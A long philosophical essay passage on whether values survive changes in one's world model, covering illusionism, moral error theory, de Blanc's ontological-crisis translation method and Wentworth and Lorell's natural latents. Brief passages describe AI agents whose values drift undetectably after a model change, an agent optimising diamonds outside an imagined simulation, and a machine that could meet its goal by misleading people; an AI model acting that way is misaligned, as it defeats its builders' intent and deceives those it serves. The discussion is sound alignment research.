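An illusionist can also deny that the value has to move to something else. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who has studied which beings deserve moral concern, describes spraining his ankle, feeling the pain and hoping that, whatever it was, nothing like it happens to fish. His hope is about the state he was actually in and doesn't depend on a theory of that state. Muehlhauser doesn't endorse this as his considered view, but the example is a good model of how a value could survive. Kammerer considers a related explanation of why Zombie Piotr seems better off. People can't shake the illusion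 of felt quality, so they imagine that Zombie Piotr lacks something they have. If illusionism is true, they are in the same condition. Kammerer calls this the most attractive way for an illusionist to reject Phenomenal Value, though he worries that it can't be tested.

A central question in an exchange between Kammerer and the philosopher Leonard Dung is what would count as "like" the state Muehlhauser was in. By then Kammerer had come to argue, in a 2022 paper, that phenomenal consciousness probably has no distinctive moral importance. Dung defends its importance against two of Kammerer's arguments in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, and Kammerer responds in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

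Kammerer's first argument is that there may often be no fact about whether another creature is conscious. Suppose that the conscious states in humans are the ones whose content is available throughout the brain, and that these states always involve a certain kind of activity in the cortex. A machine's states could have the first property without the second. If we pick out consciousness only by pointing inward at our own states, nothing determines which property we mean. Kammerer compares this to regularly meeting identical twins who each say their name is Bob. You may be sure that Bob is one person, but that doesn't make "Bob" refer to one twin rather than the other.

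Dung replies that our concept of consciousness is richer than this suggests. It includes beliefs about what conscious beings can do and how their minds work, and these beliefs could determine which property we mean. He accepts that some borderline cases would remain, but he expects them to be rare and thinks that any rival basis for moral status, such as having preferences, would have them too. In an earlier article, Dung argued that illusionism gives reason to doubt that consciousness is a single all-or-nothing property.

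Kammerer answers that our beliefs about consciousness conflict. Many people think a nation of people following instructions could not be conscious as a whole, even if together they imitated the workings of a brain. This suggests that neurons matter. But many also think they would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons with silicon parts that did the same job, which suggests that neurons don't matter. He seems right that our shared concept of consciousness doesn't settle the hard cases. This is a problem for Muehlhauser's hope when it extends to fish or machines, but hardly for his wish that his ankle would stop hurting.

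The second argument concerns how we know that pain is bad. Many people think they can tell just by introspection. Kammerer asks why we should trust introspection about pain's badness if it is wrong about what pain is. Dung points out that introspection reliably distinguishes pain from the smell of hot chocolate. He thinks it goes wrong only when it presents experience as non-physical, and the judgement that pain is bad is compatible with physicalism.

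Kammerer replies that people's confidence that pain is bad has been more like the belief that the Bible is infallible than the belief that it contains some historical truth. Finding one mistake in the Bible should badly shake the first belief but needn't weaken the second much. This is a good reason to stop being certain that pain is bad, but we can act on a belief without being certain of it. Kammerer also distinguishes the claim that consciousness matters from the claim that it matters more than similar unconscious states. Dung defends only the first, and most of Kammerer's objections are to the second.

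*Defending Sentientism* argues that illusionists such as Daniel Dennett deny neither consciousness nor suffering, only a certain conception of them. If so, their view threatens only those who base moral status on felt qualities as philosophers have traditionally defined them. In a May talk, *Varieties of Sentientism About Moral Standing*, Dung (2026) presented introspection as one of four sources of support for the view that moral standing depends on the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The others include how well the view fits our judgements about which beings have moral standing, and how much it explains. Having these other sources makes the view less dependent on introspection. But Kammerer argues that our concept of consciousness also comes from introspection, so judgements about particular cases may contain the same mistake.

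### If nothing has moral authority

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral claims presuppose an authority that binds people regardless of what they want, and that nothing has such authority. This view is called *moral error theory*, and it implies that claims such as "stealing is wrong" are false.

One reply resembles Johnston's minimalism. People once believed in absolute motion, but someone who said that a cart was moving could still be right. If absolute authority is something people believe about morality rather than part of what moral words mean, many moral claims may be true as they stand. Richard Joyce, another error theorist, disagrees. People condemn a murderer without first asking whether he cares about morality, and Joyce thinks that a system of values without this feature would not be a morality. But people could condemn the murderer by their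 own standards without supposing that he would be irrational to ignore those standards.

Even if error theory is true, it may undermine fewer of our values than it appears to. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith distinguishes caring directly about things like honesty and the welfare of one's children from caring about doing whatever is right. If you would feed a hungry child even after learning that, according to the moral facts, the child's hunger doesn't matter, your concern doesn't depend on moral facts, and you can keep it if there are none. Error theory undermines only the desire to do whatever is right, because nothing is right if the theory is true.

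Philosophers who accept error theory disagree about what to do with moral thought and language, a question often called the "now what" problem. Suppose someone finds a wallet in an empty street. In the past, they would have returned it because they thought keeping it was wrong.

| Proposal | Premise that carries the argument | What happens to the moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish moral talk and belief | Morality does more harm than good | It lapses |
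| Pretend that morality is true | Pretence has much of the practical benefit of belief | It lapses as a belief but still guides action |
| Keep moral beliefs in daily life | People can believe in practice what they reject on reflection | It stands, along with the error |
| Substitute something real | Something without the error can do the same job | It moves |

None of the defenders can say that people morally ought to follow their advice. They have to appeal to other things people want, so most of their premises are predictions about human behaviour.

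Abolitionists such as Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner argue that moral belief makes conflicts harder to settle, because each side thinks it is morally right and that compromise would be a betrayal. Without moral beliefs, someone who finds a wallet might still return it out of sympathy for its owner. The argument depends on sympathy and self-interest being enough to motivate such behaviour in general, including towards people the finder doesn't like.

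Joyce recommends pretending, a position called *fictionalism*. He gives the example of someone who tells himself that he must do fifty sit-ups. Telling himself this keeps him from giving up, even though he knows that stopping a little earlier would do no harm. The finder could similarly treat keeping the wallet as out of the question without believing that it is wrong. Joyce's proposal works only if the pretence holds under temptation, which is also when the finder has most reason to remember that they are pretending.

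Jonas Olson's *conservationism* avoids this difficulty by letting people go on believing. They would reject morality when doing philosophy and otherwise think as they always had. Parfit's remarks about the self make this psychologically plausible, since he thinks people can accept one view on reflection and still feel as if another were true. But Parfit describes a conflict that people fall into, while conservationists would have to choose to maintain one. If the finder asks why they should return the wallet, they may start doing philosophy and so reject morality while deciding what to do.

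Pretending and keeping also make the finder's commitment to morality instrumental, at least on reflection, by the definitions used for Lien and Bao. The finder once cared about doing right for its own sake, but now has a reason to think in moral terms only because it is useful, and would have no reason to continue if something else controlled their impulses better. Allport's examples suggest that the commitment might become terminal again with practice, as going to sea did for the banker who no longer needed the wages.

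Substitution comes closest to saving the value. Matt Lutz argues that error theorists should replace their moral beliefs with nearby beliefs that don't contain the error, while Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge suggest using moral words to express attitudes instead of describing facts. The finder could take "wrong" to mean "harmful" or "against rules that everyone could accept", or could use it to express firm disapproval. With any of these substitutes, the finder would probably return the wallet. But the finder's judgment of a comforting lie to a dying friend might depend on the substitute, because the lie may harm nobody and still break a rule that everyone could accept.

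## Computing a translation between the old and new world models

An error theorist who takes "wrong" to mean "harmful" has chosen a substitute by thinking about what the old word was for. In his 2011 paper on ontological crises, de Blanc tried to compute such a substitute by comparing the old world model with the new one. If we apply his method to Bao's shrine, we get the strange result that Bao would value lighting incense exactly as much after learning there are no ghosts as he did before.

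### States, actions and observations

De Blanc works with *finite state models*, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then makes an observation that depends only on the new state. Both the move and the observation can involve chance.

In his example, an agent is in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into the wall at either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between, so the two middle cells look the same to it. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function U is 1 for that cell and 0 for the others.

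Two kinds of matrix describe the model. Each action *x* has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one starting state. For example, in the matrix for stepping left, the column for cell 3 has a 1 in the row for cell 2 and 0s elsewhere. The output matrix A has a column for each state and a row for each possible observation, so in the corridor it has four columns and three rows.

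The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Its old model, O₀, has four states and its new model, O₁, has five, but U still covers only the original four. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ that goes from the new states back to the old ones, so that the agent can look up the value of a new state in the old utility function. The map is *stochastic*, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function, written U∘φ, gives a new state *s* the value

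U′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the old states *o*. If φ divides a new state equally between an old state worth 1 and an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.5.

Yudkowsky's default rule for warmth has the same form, but it takes the link between heat and particles from physics, whereas de Blanc wants to calculate φ from the models themselves.

### What counts as a good translation

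He sets three requirements:

1. φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism. This means that if the states of one model match those of the other one for one, with the same effects of actions and the same observations, φ should follow that match.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

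De Blanc concedes that the second requirement may seem irrelevant, because an agent would have no need to replace a model with an isomorphic one. He includes it as a special case of the third. He defends the third by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so we can expect them to resemble each other.

To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be a true inverse of φ. He takes from the computer science notion of *bisimulation* the idea that an agent should be able to use either model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Both models use the same list of observations,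 so the agent doesn't need to translate those back, and A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same should hold when the new model simulates the old one.

De Blanc measures closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares a true probability distribution *p* with an approximation *q*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) × ln(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*))

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the true model is certain of an outcome to which the approximation gives a probability of 0.5, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimise

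Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where both sums run over the actions *x*.

The paper prints the two observation terms as φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ instead of A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹. This is almost certainly a mistake, because in the corridor φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀ has three rows, so φ⁻¹A₀ is undefined. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words, that A₀φ should be close to A₁.

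### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc searched for the best pair of maps by hill-climbing. A program that does this starts from random values, makes small changes, and keeps those that improve the result. It can get stuck at a *local optimum*, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere. His program found several of these, and he reported the best result from ten runs:

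| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc thought this the most plausible answer, though there is a weak case for standing one cell short, since the corridor is longer than the agent had expected.

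This is an easy test because the agent can see when it is at the right end, and only one cell in each model looks like that. The middle of the corridor is harder. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of its four old cells, its translated utility would be 1 for new cell 4, 0.496 for new cell 3 and 0 for the rest. That seems sensible, since the new middle cell corresponds equally well to either of the old middle cells. The corridor is symmetric, so the small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 probably comes from the search.

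De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This is fair for the old cells, since the middle two come back as themselves with probabilities of 0.851 and 0.856, and the end cells almost always do. It is much less true of the new cells. The middle one comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, which makes it a less likely result than either of its neighbours. The old model also simulates movement from this cell badly. A step to the right should lead to new cell 4, but the simulation gives that cell a probability of about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50.

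The local optima are a further worry, because an agent that stopped at a worse one would end up with different values. Pärnpuu reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of what might go wrong when an artificial agent's world model changes. Armstrong thought the most dangerous outcome was an agent with its old utility function plus a lot of noise, because its builders would struggle to detect the change. A utility function that had become complete nonsense might be easier to detect.

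### Incense without a ghost

The corridor's right end still exists when the agent learns about the fifth cell. To see how the method handles an object that is missing from the new model, suppose Bao's old model has two states. In one, the incense is lit and a ghost is happy. In the other, the incense is unlit and the ghost is unhappy. He can light the incense or put it out, and he can see whether there is smoke. A happy ghost is worth 5 to him and an unhappy one 0. His new model also has two states, "lit" and "unlit", with the same actions and observations but no ghost.

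The two models are isomorphic. In both, lighting the incense leads to the lit state, putting it out leads to the unlit state, and only the lit state produces smoke. If φ matches "lit" with "lit and happy" and "unlit" with "unlit and unhappy", each model simulates the other perfectly and every term in de Blanc's total is 0. Any other map does worse because it would predict the smoke wrongly. Lighting incense is therefore still worth 5 to Bao.

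LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* describes the method as a way of avoiding a crisis, and it does so here, since Bao carries on as if nothing had happened. The ghost appeared in his old model only as part of the name of a state, and the first requirement is to ignore names. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with some other measure wouldn't change the result, because the second requirement already forces it. The example also shows why de Blanc was wrong to think that an agent never needs to replace a model with an isomorphic one. Bao needed to do so even though his predictions about smoke were fine, because he was mistaken about what exists.

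The fact that the ghost added nothing to Bao's predictions doesn't show that he really valued burning incense all along. Suppose his neighbour has never believed in ghosts and simply loves to see incense burning, which he values at 5. The neighbour's model has the same structure as Bao's old one, so the method would treat the two men alike, even though only the neighbour still has what he wanted. Bao might decide to keep burning incense as a replacement for pleasing the ghosts, but he would need a reason for that choice, and the isomorphism doesn't provide one.

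Every state in Bao's old model contains a ghost, so φ has to match each new state with old states that contain one. Adding states without a ghost would still not determine φ. Suppose the old model has four states, with the incense lit or unlit and a ghost present or absent, and Bao values both states without a ghost at 0. The new state "lit" could then correspond to "lit with a happy ghost", "lit with no ghost" or any mixture of the two, since all of them predict the same smoke.

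The obvious choice is "lit with no ghost", but the method doesn't make it. The new model also has to simulate the old one, including the old states in which there is a ghost. If φ gives "lit with a happy ghost" a probability of *a* and "lit with no ghost" the rest, the terms that depend on *a* add up to

−2 ln *a* − 2 ln(1 − *a*)

This is lowest when *a* is 0.5. The method therefore treats burning incense as half a happy ghost and values it at 2.5, although Bao's new model contains no ghosts.

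Leaving room for doubt doesn't correct the error either. De Blanc expects that in practice an agent would spread its probability over many models, and that the utility function for each would be ready before anyone turned the agent on. Suppose Bao gives the original two-state ghost model a probability of 1% and the new one 99%. Lighting incense is then worth

(0.01 × 5) + (0.99 × 5) = 5

When we earlier counted a world without ghosts as 0, the same 1% chance made an offering worth only 0.05.

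If the old model made false predictions, the method can fail in another way. Suppose Bao had also believed that a happy ghost always brings a good harvest and an unhappy one a bad harvest. In his new model, harvests have nothing to do with incense, so there is a state in which the incense is lit and the harvest is bad. No old state or mixture of old states gives that combination any probability. The divergence is therefore infinite for every φ, and the method cannot identify a best map. An agent could avoid this by having its old model give every observation at least a small probability, but de Blanc doesn't discuss the problem. This is a serious omission, since failed predictions are a common reason for giving up a model.

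### Objections to matching by structure

De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc. It works for only one class of models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He hoped that others would develop better methods, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values.

In a 2011 discussion thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that choosing and upgrading a world model involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was doomed, or at least highly premature. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap the two distributions, and whether this would make an agent behave erratically as it moved between models.

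The second reader was right that the choice needs a justification, but the lack of symmetry matters less than it seems. The total counts each model once as the true one and once as the approximation, so swapping the models leaves it unchanged. Repeated translation is a bigger problem. Suppose the agent that wanted to stand in old cell 3 adopted the five-cell model, then returned to the four-cell one, translating its current utility function each time. Back in its original model, it would now value cell 3 at about 0.86 and cell 2 at 0.13. An agent can avoid this by always translating from its original utility function, which is de Blanc's plan for handling many models.

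A later reader objected to constructing φ from structure at all, because the evidence for a new model usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, changed the range of possible velocities and also gave a rule for combining velocities in the new range. This objection fits Bao's case well. Whatever persuaded him that there are no ghosts also showed him which part of his old model to delete, and de Blanc's method doesn't use that information.

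The same reader worried that a translated utility function might be too coarse. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, and then learns that the line has positions 0 to 99. If φ matches each new position with the old one that contained it, positions 50 to 59 are all worth 5, and the agent has no reason to move from 51 to 58. The reader wanted the value to rise steadily and proposed that designers give an agent *meta-preferences*, such as a preference for smooth and simple utility functions, to fill in the gaps. Someone replied that a stochastic φ can already blend one old position gradually into the next. That is true, but the best-fitting map may not do so. A preference for smooth and simple functions also wouldn't settle whether to count Bao's ghosts, because such a function could either include them or leave them out.

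Philosophers of science call statements that link a category in one theory to a category in another *bridge laws*. A standard example links heat to the motion of molecules. Pärnpuu argues that a change of world model is fairly easy to handle when such a law exists, but finds it hard to imagine what would justify moving from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases". De Blanc's φ is in effect a set of bridge laws whose only support is that they fit. In the incense example, it links a happy ghost perfectly to a burning stick. Two states can match in structure without referring to the same thing, and guaranteeing that they refer to the same thing would require further conditions on the models.

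A poor fit can also be hard to interpret. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that high-level models rarely match low-level ones exactly. A contradiction may be harmless, because the high-level model is a known approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revising. De Blanc's total measures the size of the mismatch, but a large mismatch could be of either kind.

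Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* argues that deciding what an old term now covers is partly a question of value. Suppose a machine is designed to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. When it later learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts. Humans face a similar question when they ask whether a chimpanzee is a person. They can know all about the animal's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much to care about it.

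When several matches are possible, Arbital recommends that a machine ask its programmers which one they meant, and advises against optimising a weighted mixture of them, which is what a stochastic φ produces. Asking would be much better in the four-state version of the incense example, because Bao could say at once that "lit" now means "lit with no ghost". But a machine might have trouble working out who to ask. If its original model described its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and it now finds only quantum fields, it has to translate "programmers" into the new model before it can ask them anything.

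### Agents that never leave their first model

De Blanc's agent gives up one model and adopts another. In a discussion of Armstrong's ranking, one commenter pointed out that some agents could never do this. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to different possibilities before it observes anything. If its designers define both the prior and the utility function in terms of the same ontology, the agent can only form beliefs in those terms. It may become more and more confused by new evidence, or it may find a way to explain the evidence within the original ontology. Either way, its utility function still applies without translation.

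Arbital describes such an agent, called AIXI-atomic. It has unlimited computing power but considers only universes made of classical atoms, and its goal is to make diamonds. When it sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on its webcam. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Its behavior is hard to predict, but it probably wouldn't make many diamonds in our universe.

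This agent has no reason to prefer one universe made of quarks to another, so it behaves exactly like an agent that accepts modern physics but thinks all such universes are equally good. AIXI-atomic's builders therefore don't get what they wanted, even though it never has a crisis. The missing step is for the agent to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it. That overlooks de Blanc's formula, although his would be useless for a model the size of a universe.

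A version of Bao built like this would keep the value only because he could not learn that there are no ghosts. If his prior covered only worlds that contain ghosts, he would explain a bad harvest after a generous offering by supposing that the ghosts were testing him or no longer wanted rice.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) describes a machine that can change its world model but fails in another way. Its programmers give it examples of outcomes, labelled by how much diamond each contains, and a tool that picks out the atoms in its world model. The machine then develops a new model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no carbon in it. The machine therefore values every outcome in the new model equally, and acts on whatever tiny probability it still gives to worlds in which carbon atoms are fundamental.

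The machine loses a value whose object still exists because it looks for the object under its old description. The opposite happens with the incense, where De Blanc's method ignores the description and so lets Bao keep a value whose object is gone. A better method would have to use the description without requiring an exact match in the new model.

Soares suggests that a machine might do this by going back to its labelled examples and using its better understanding of the world to work out what the labels referred to, though he thinks formalising this will take new ideas. A commenter on the Arbital page was more optimistic, and thought a machine could relearn what a "programmer" is under a new theory of physics by whatever process it used the first time. Both suggestions are promising for diamonds, because the examples would include real ones, but they offer less to Bao, whose only examples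 of contented ghosts were good harvests and untroubled dreams.

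## Conditions under which two world models must share a variable

De Blanc's method looks for the best available map between two world models, even when nothing in the new model corresponds to the old model's ghosts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a translation must exist. They proved that if two agents make the same predictions about part of the world, one agent's model must contain certain hidden variables from the other's, though perhaps in a form that is hard to recognise.

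Two theories can make exactly the same predictions while positing completely different hidden things, a problem Quine made famous. In practice, people's concepts agree much more than this would suggest. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it might refer to before they heard it. Starting from Quine's problem, Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee such agreement.

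### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Bao's family keeps two yearly records. The farm ledger lists whether the harvest was good and whether the tax collector came. The household diary lists whether the family slept well and whether the dog had puppies. In half of all years the weather is mild, the harvest is good and everyone sleeps well. In the other half the weather is harsh, the harvest is bad and everyone sleeps badly. The tax collector and the puppies each arrive in half of all years, at random.

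Bao and his neighbour, who has never believed in ghosts, agree on the probability of every combination of entries. Bao explains the entries by whether the ghosts are content, and the neighbour explains them by whether the weather is mild. Let X₁ be the year's ledger, X₂ the year's diary and Λ a hidden variable in someone's model. Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions are:

1. *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
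2. *Redundancy*: either record is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The weather satisfies both conditions. Once you know that the year was mild, you learn nothing more about the diary by reading the ledger. You can also work out the weather from either the harvest or the family's sleep alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. You can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you learn almost nothing about the particles in one portion by examining those in a distant one.

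One theorem shows that a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of any variable that mediates between the same observations in the other agent's model. The mediating variable may contain extra information, but anyone who knows its value can work out the natural latent.

### Why every model must contain the copied bit

In the example, each record contains a copy of one random bit, mild or harsh, along with some private noise. Suppose that a neural network predicts the records using an internal variable M that mediates between them, and that for some value of M the harvest still has a 0.7 chance of being good. Good harvests and good sleep always go together, so good sleep also has a chance of 0.7. By mediation, the chance of a good harvest with bad sleep is

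0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

But that combination never occurs. The same contradiction arises for every probability except 0 and 1, so M must determine whether the year was good.

The general proof uses the same idea. Any variable R that satisfies redundancy equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so these two are always equal. If M mediates, they are also independent given M. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies, so M must determine R.

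Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. The ledger mediates between the ledger and the diary, because someone who has read the ledger can learn nothing more about it from the diary. The diary mediates for the same reason. Another agent could therefore use either record as its hidden variable. A variable that is a function of every possible mediator must be a function of each record, which is the redundancy condition.

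An earlier essay, *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), applies the theorem to a hard-to-interpret model. One agent explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while another predicts them with a large neural network. The first hundred numbers reveal the die's bias fairly precisely, as do the next hundred, and the bias accounts for everything the two batches have in common. If a researcher finds activity in the network that mediates between the batches, that activity must at least approximately encode the bias, even if nothing in the network looks like a die.

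### Ghosts, weather and heat

In Bao's model, the ghosts are content in exactly the years that his neighbour calls mild. Both variables are natural latents, so each is a function of the other, and "the ghosts are content" translates into "the weather was mild". This translation has better support than de Blanc's match between a happy ghost and a burning stick of incense, because any model that explained the two records would have to contain this bit of information.

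But Bao didn't want mild weather. The theorem shows that two variables carry the same information about the records, but it doesn't cover anything else people believe about those variables. Bao believed that the ghosts were his dead relatives and could enjoy things, while his neighbour believes neither of these things about the weather.

Suppose Bao also believes in a great-grandmother's ghost who is cheerful in half of all years, at random, and whose moods affect nothing. If we add her mood to the ghosts' general contentment, the combined variable still mediates between the records. But her mood can't be inferred from either record, so it fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The neighbour's model explains the same records without a variable for her.

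This failure alone doesn't show that she doesn't exist. The customer who paid for a name on a plaque in space may never see evidence of whether it is there. The name fails the redundancy condition for every record the customer will read, but it may well be on the plaque. A commenter on *Natural Latents* noted that people often care about things that observations from ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

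Heat is a more favourable case. A scientist who believed in caloric needed some variable to explain why thermometers at opposite ends of a bath agree. Any later theory that explained the agreement had to contain the same variable, so the scientist could keep the same measure of how hot the bath was after learning that caloric doesn't exist. This gives the person who loved warmth a reason to look for it in the motion of particles instead of in electricity, because that motion explains why the thermometers agree. It doesn't show that the person should value what the thermometers measure.

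The theorem also requires the two models to agree in their predictions, but people often give up a world model because it predicts badly. Bao may have thought that offerings improved the harvest, which his neighbour never believed. However, the agents need to agree only about the observations they have chosen. A reply to a comment on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that they can have learned from different sources and disagree about other things. Bao and his neighbour can therefore compare their models of the ledger and the diary and leave out the offerings. De Blanc's method compares whole models, so one bad prediction can make it fail. But leaving out the offerings means ignoring the evidence that should have made Bao doubt the ghosts.

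### Noise and near agreement

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the two conditions to older ideas in information theory. Gács and Körner measured the information that one can recover from either of two variables alone. Wyner measured the least information that, once it is known, makes the variables independent. An exact natural latent requires these two amounts to be equal, so few pairs of observations have one.

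A little noise is enough to separate them. If the family sleeps badly in 1% of mild years and well in 1% of harsh ones, no fact about the year can be determined with certainty from both records. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", because a randomly chosen probability distribution has probability zero of containing one. Any practical use of the theorem therefore depends on how well it tolerates errors.

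Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits. The *conditional entropy* H(R | M) is the average number of bits of information about R that someone still lacks after learning M. If M falls short of mediation by ε₁ bits, and either observation alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R, then

H(R | M) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

With the 1% noise, the ledger still shows whether the year was mild, and the diary leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Any variable that mediates exactly must therefore leave at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the weather. The weather carries 1 bit of information, so the variable must contain most of it.

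Their example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. Because the flips are independent given the bias, knowing the bias must leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

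Some hidden variables fail the redundancy condition but satisfy a weaker version of it. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) imagined a room whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. You can't infer the exact temperature from either observation, but once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin. The essay argued that whenever such a variable exists, there is also a coarser one that either observation nearly determines. In this example, the coarser variable would probably be whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror.

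The essay's proof contained an invalid step. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reported extensive searches that found no counterexample, and in August 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof. The new proof initially allowed the coarser variable's total error to be 1,771 times the original variable's, and other contributors have since reduced this factor to 96. Even with a much smaller factor, someone who valued an exact temperature would be guaranteed to find only a rough version of it in another agent's model.

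A more serious limit is that two agents can fail to share a variable even when little evidence separates their predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and a sceptic is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. About 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view, which is very little compared with a million bits. Yet the first agent's approximate natural latent contains a million bits, and the sceptic's contains none.

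Near agreement by this standard is therefore not enough. The essay later added that one way of constructing the variable does carry over between agents who nearly agree, though the guarantee weakens as the number of observations grows. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one author confirmed that the 2025 theorem requires exact agreement, but mentioned other versions that partly avoid the problem.

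Some readers of the 2024 essay doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up the brain's activity. This seems right, and the same is true of learning that ghosts don't exist. The discovery can be stated in a few words, but a believer may need to rebuild their model afterwards. A theory in which small pieces of evidence always left the hidden variables almost unchanged would be a poor account of learning.

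*Condensation*, Demski's 2025 review, describes a similar theory by Sam Eisenstat that extends the approach to more than one variable. The theory tries to explain which latent variables a model should posit, and it sorts them by which observations they help explain. One variable might cover the harvest and the family's sleep, while another covers only some of the diary entries. This is closer to how people use concepts, since few concepts bear on everything they observe. But as *Condensation and relevance* notes, the theory also starts from agents who already agree about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

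### Tracking depression

Someone might want a different test for cases like depression, which people often model as the hidden cause of several linked symptoms. No single symptom reveals how depressed someone is, so depression fails the redundancy condition when each symptom is a separate observation. Grouping the observations can help, just as each of two batches of 500 rolls reveals a die's bias far better than a single roll does. Records of someone's symptoms over two long periods might each reveal how depressed they were, but only if their condition stayed much the same.

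Demski imagines a machine that models only the links between symptoms and wants to help people get rid of depression. Convincing them that depression had gone would be deception, and adopting their cruder model would waste what the machine knows. Wentworth had suggested treating the two models as languages and finding the most faithful translation between them. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and then the machine should recognise the failure rather than act on the best of several bad translations. He also doubts that the people who want help have much reason to care about translation as such.

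He proposes that they judge the machine by their own beliefs about depression. The machine *tracks* depression if, according to their model, its estimate is robustly correlated with how depressed someone really is. The correlation must be with the hidden variable itself, because a machine that aimed to match people's own estimates could succeed by misleading them.

People can believe that someone else tracks a hidden variable better than they do. Demski describes a psychiatrist with a doctorate in psychology, a good grasp of philosophy and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Suppose a patient thinks their own judgement of whether they are depressed is right 80% of the time and the psychiatrist's is right 95% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the two make mistakes independently, then when they disagree, the patient should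 give the psychiatrist's answer a probability of

(0.95 × 0.2) ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

The patient can reach this conclusion without understanding the psychiatrist's theory or translating it into everyday terms.

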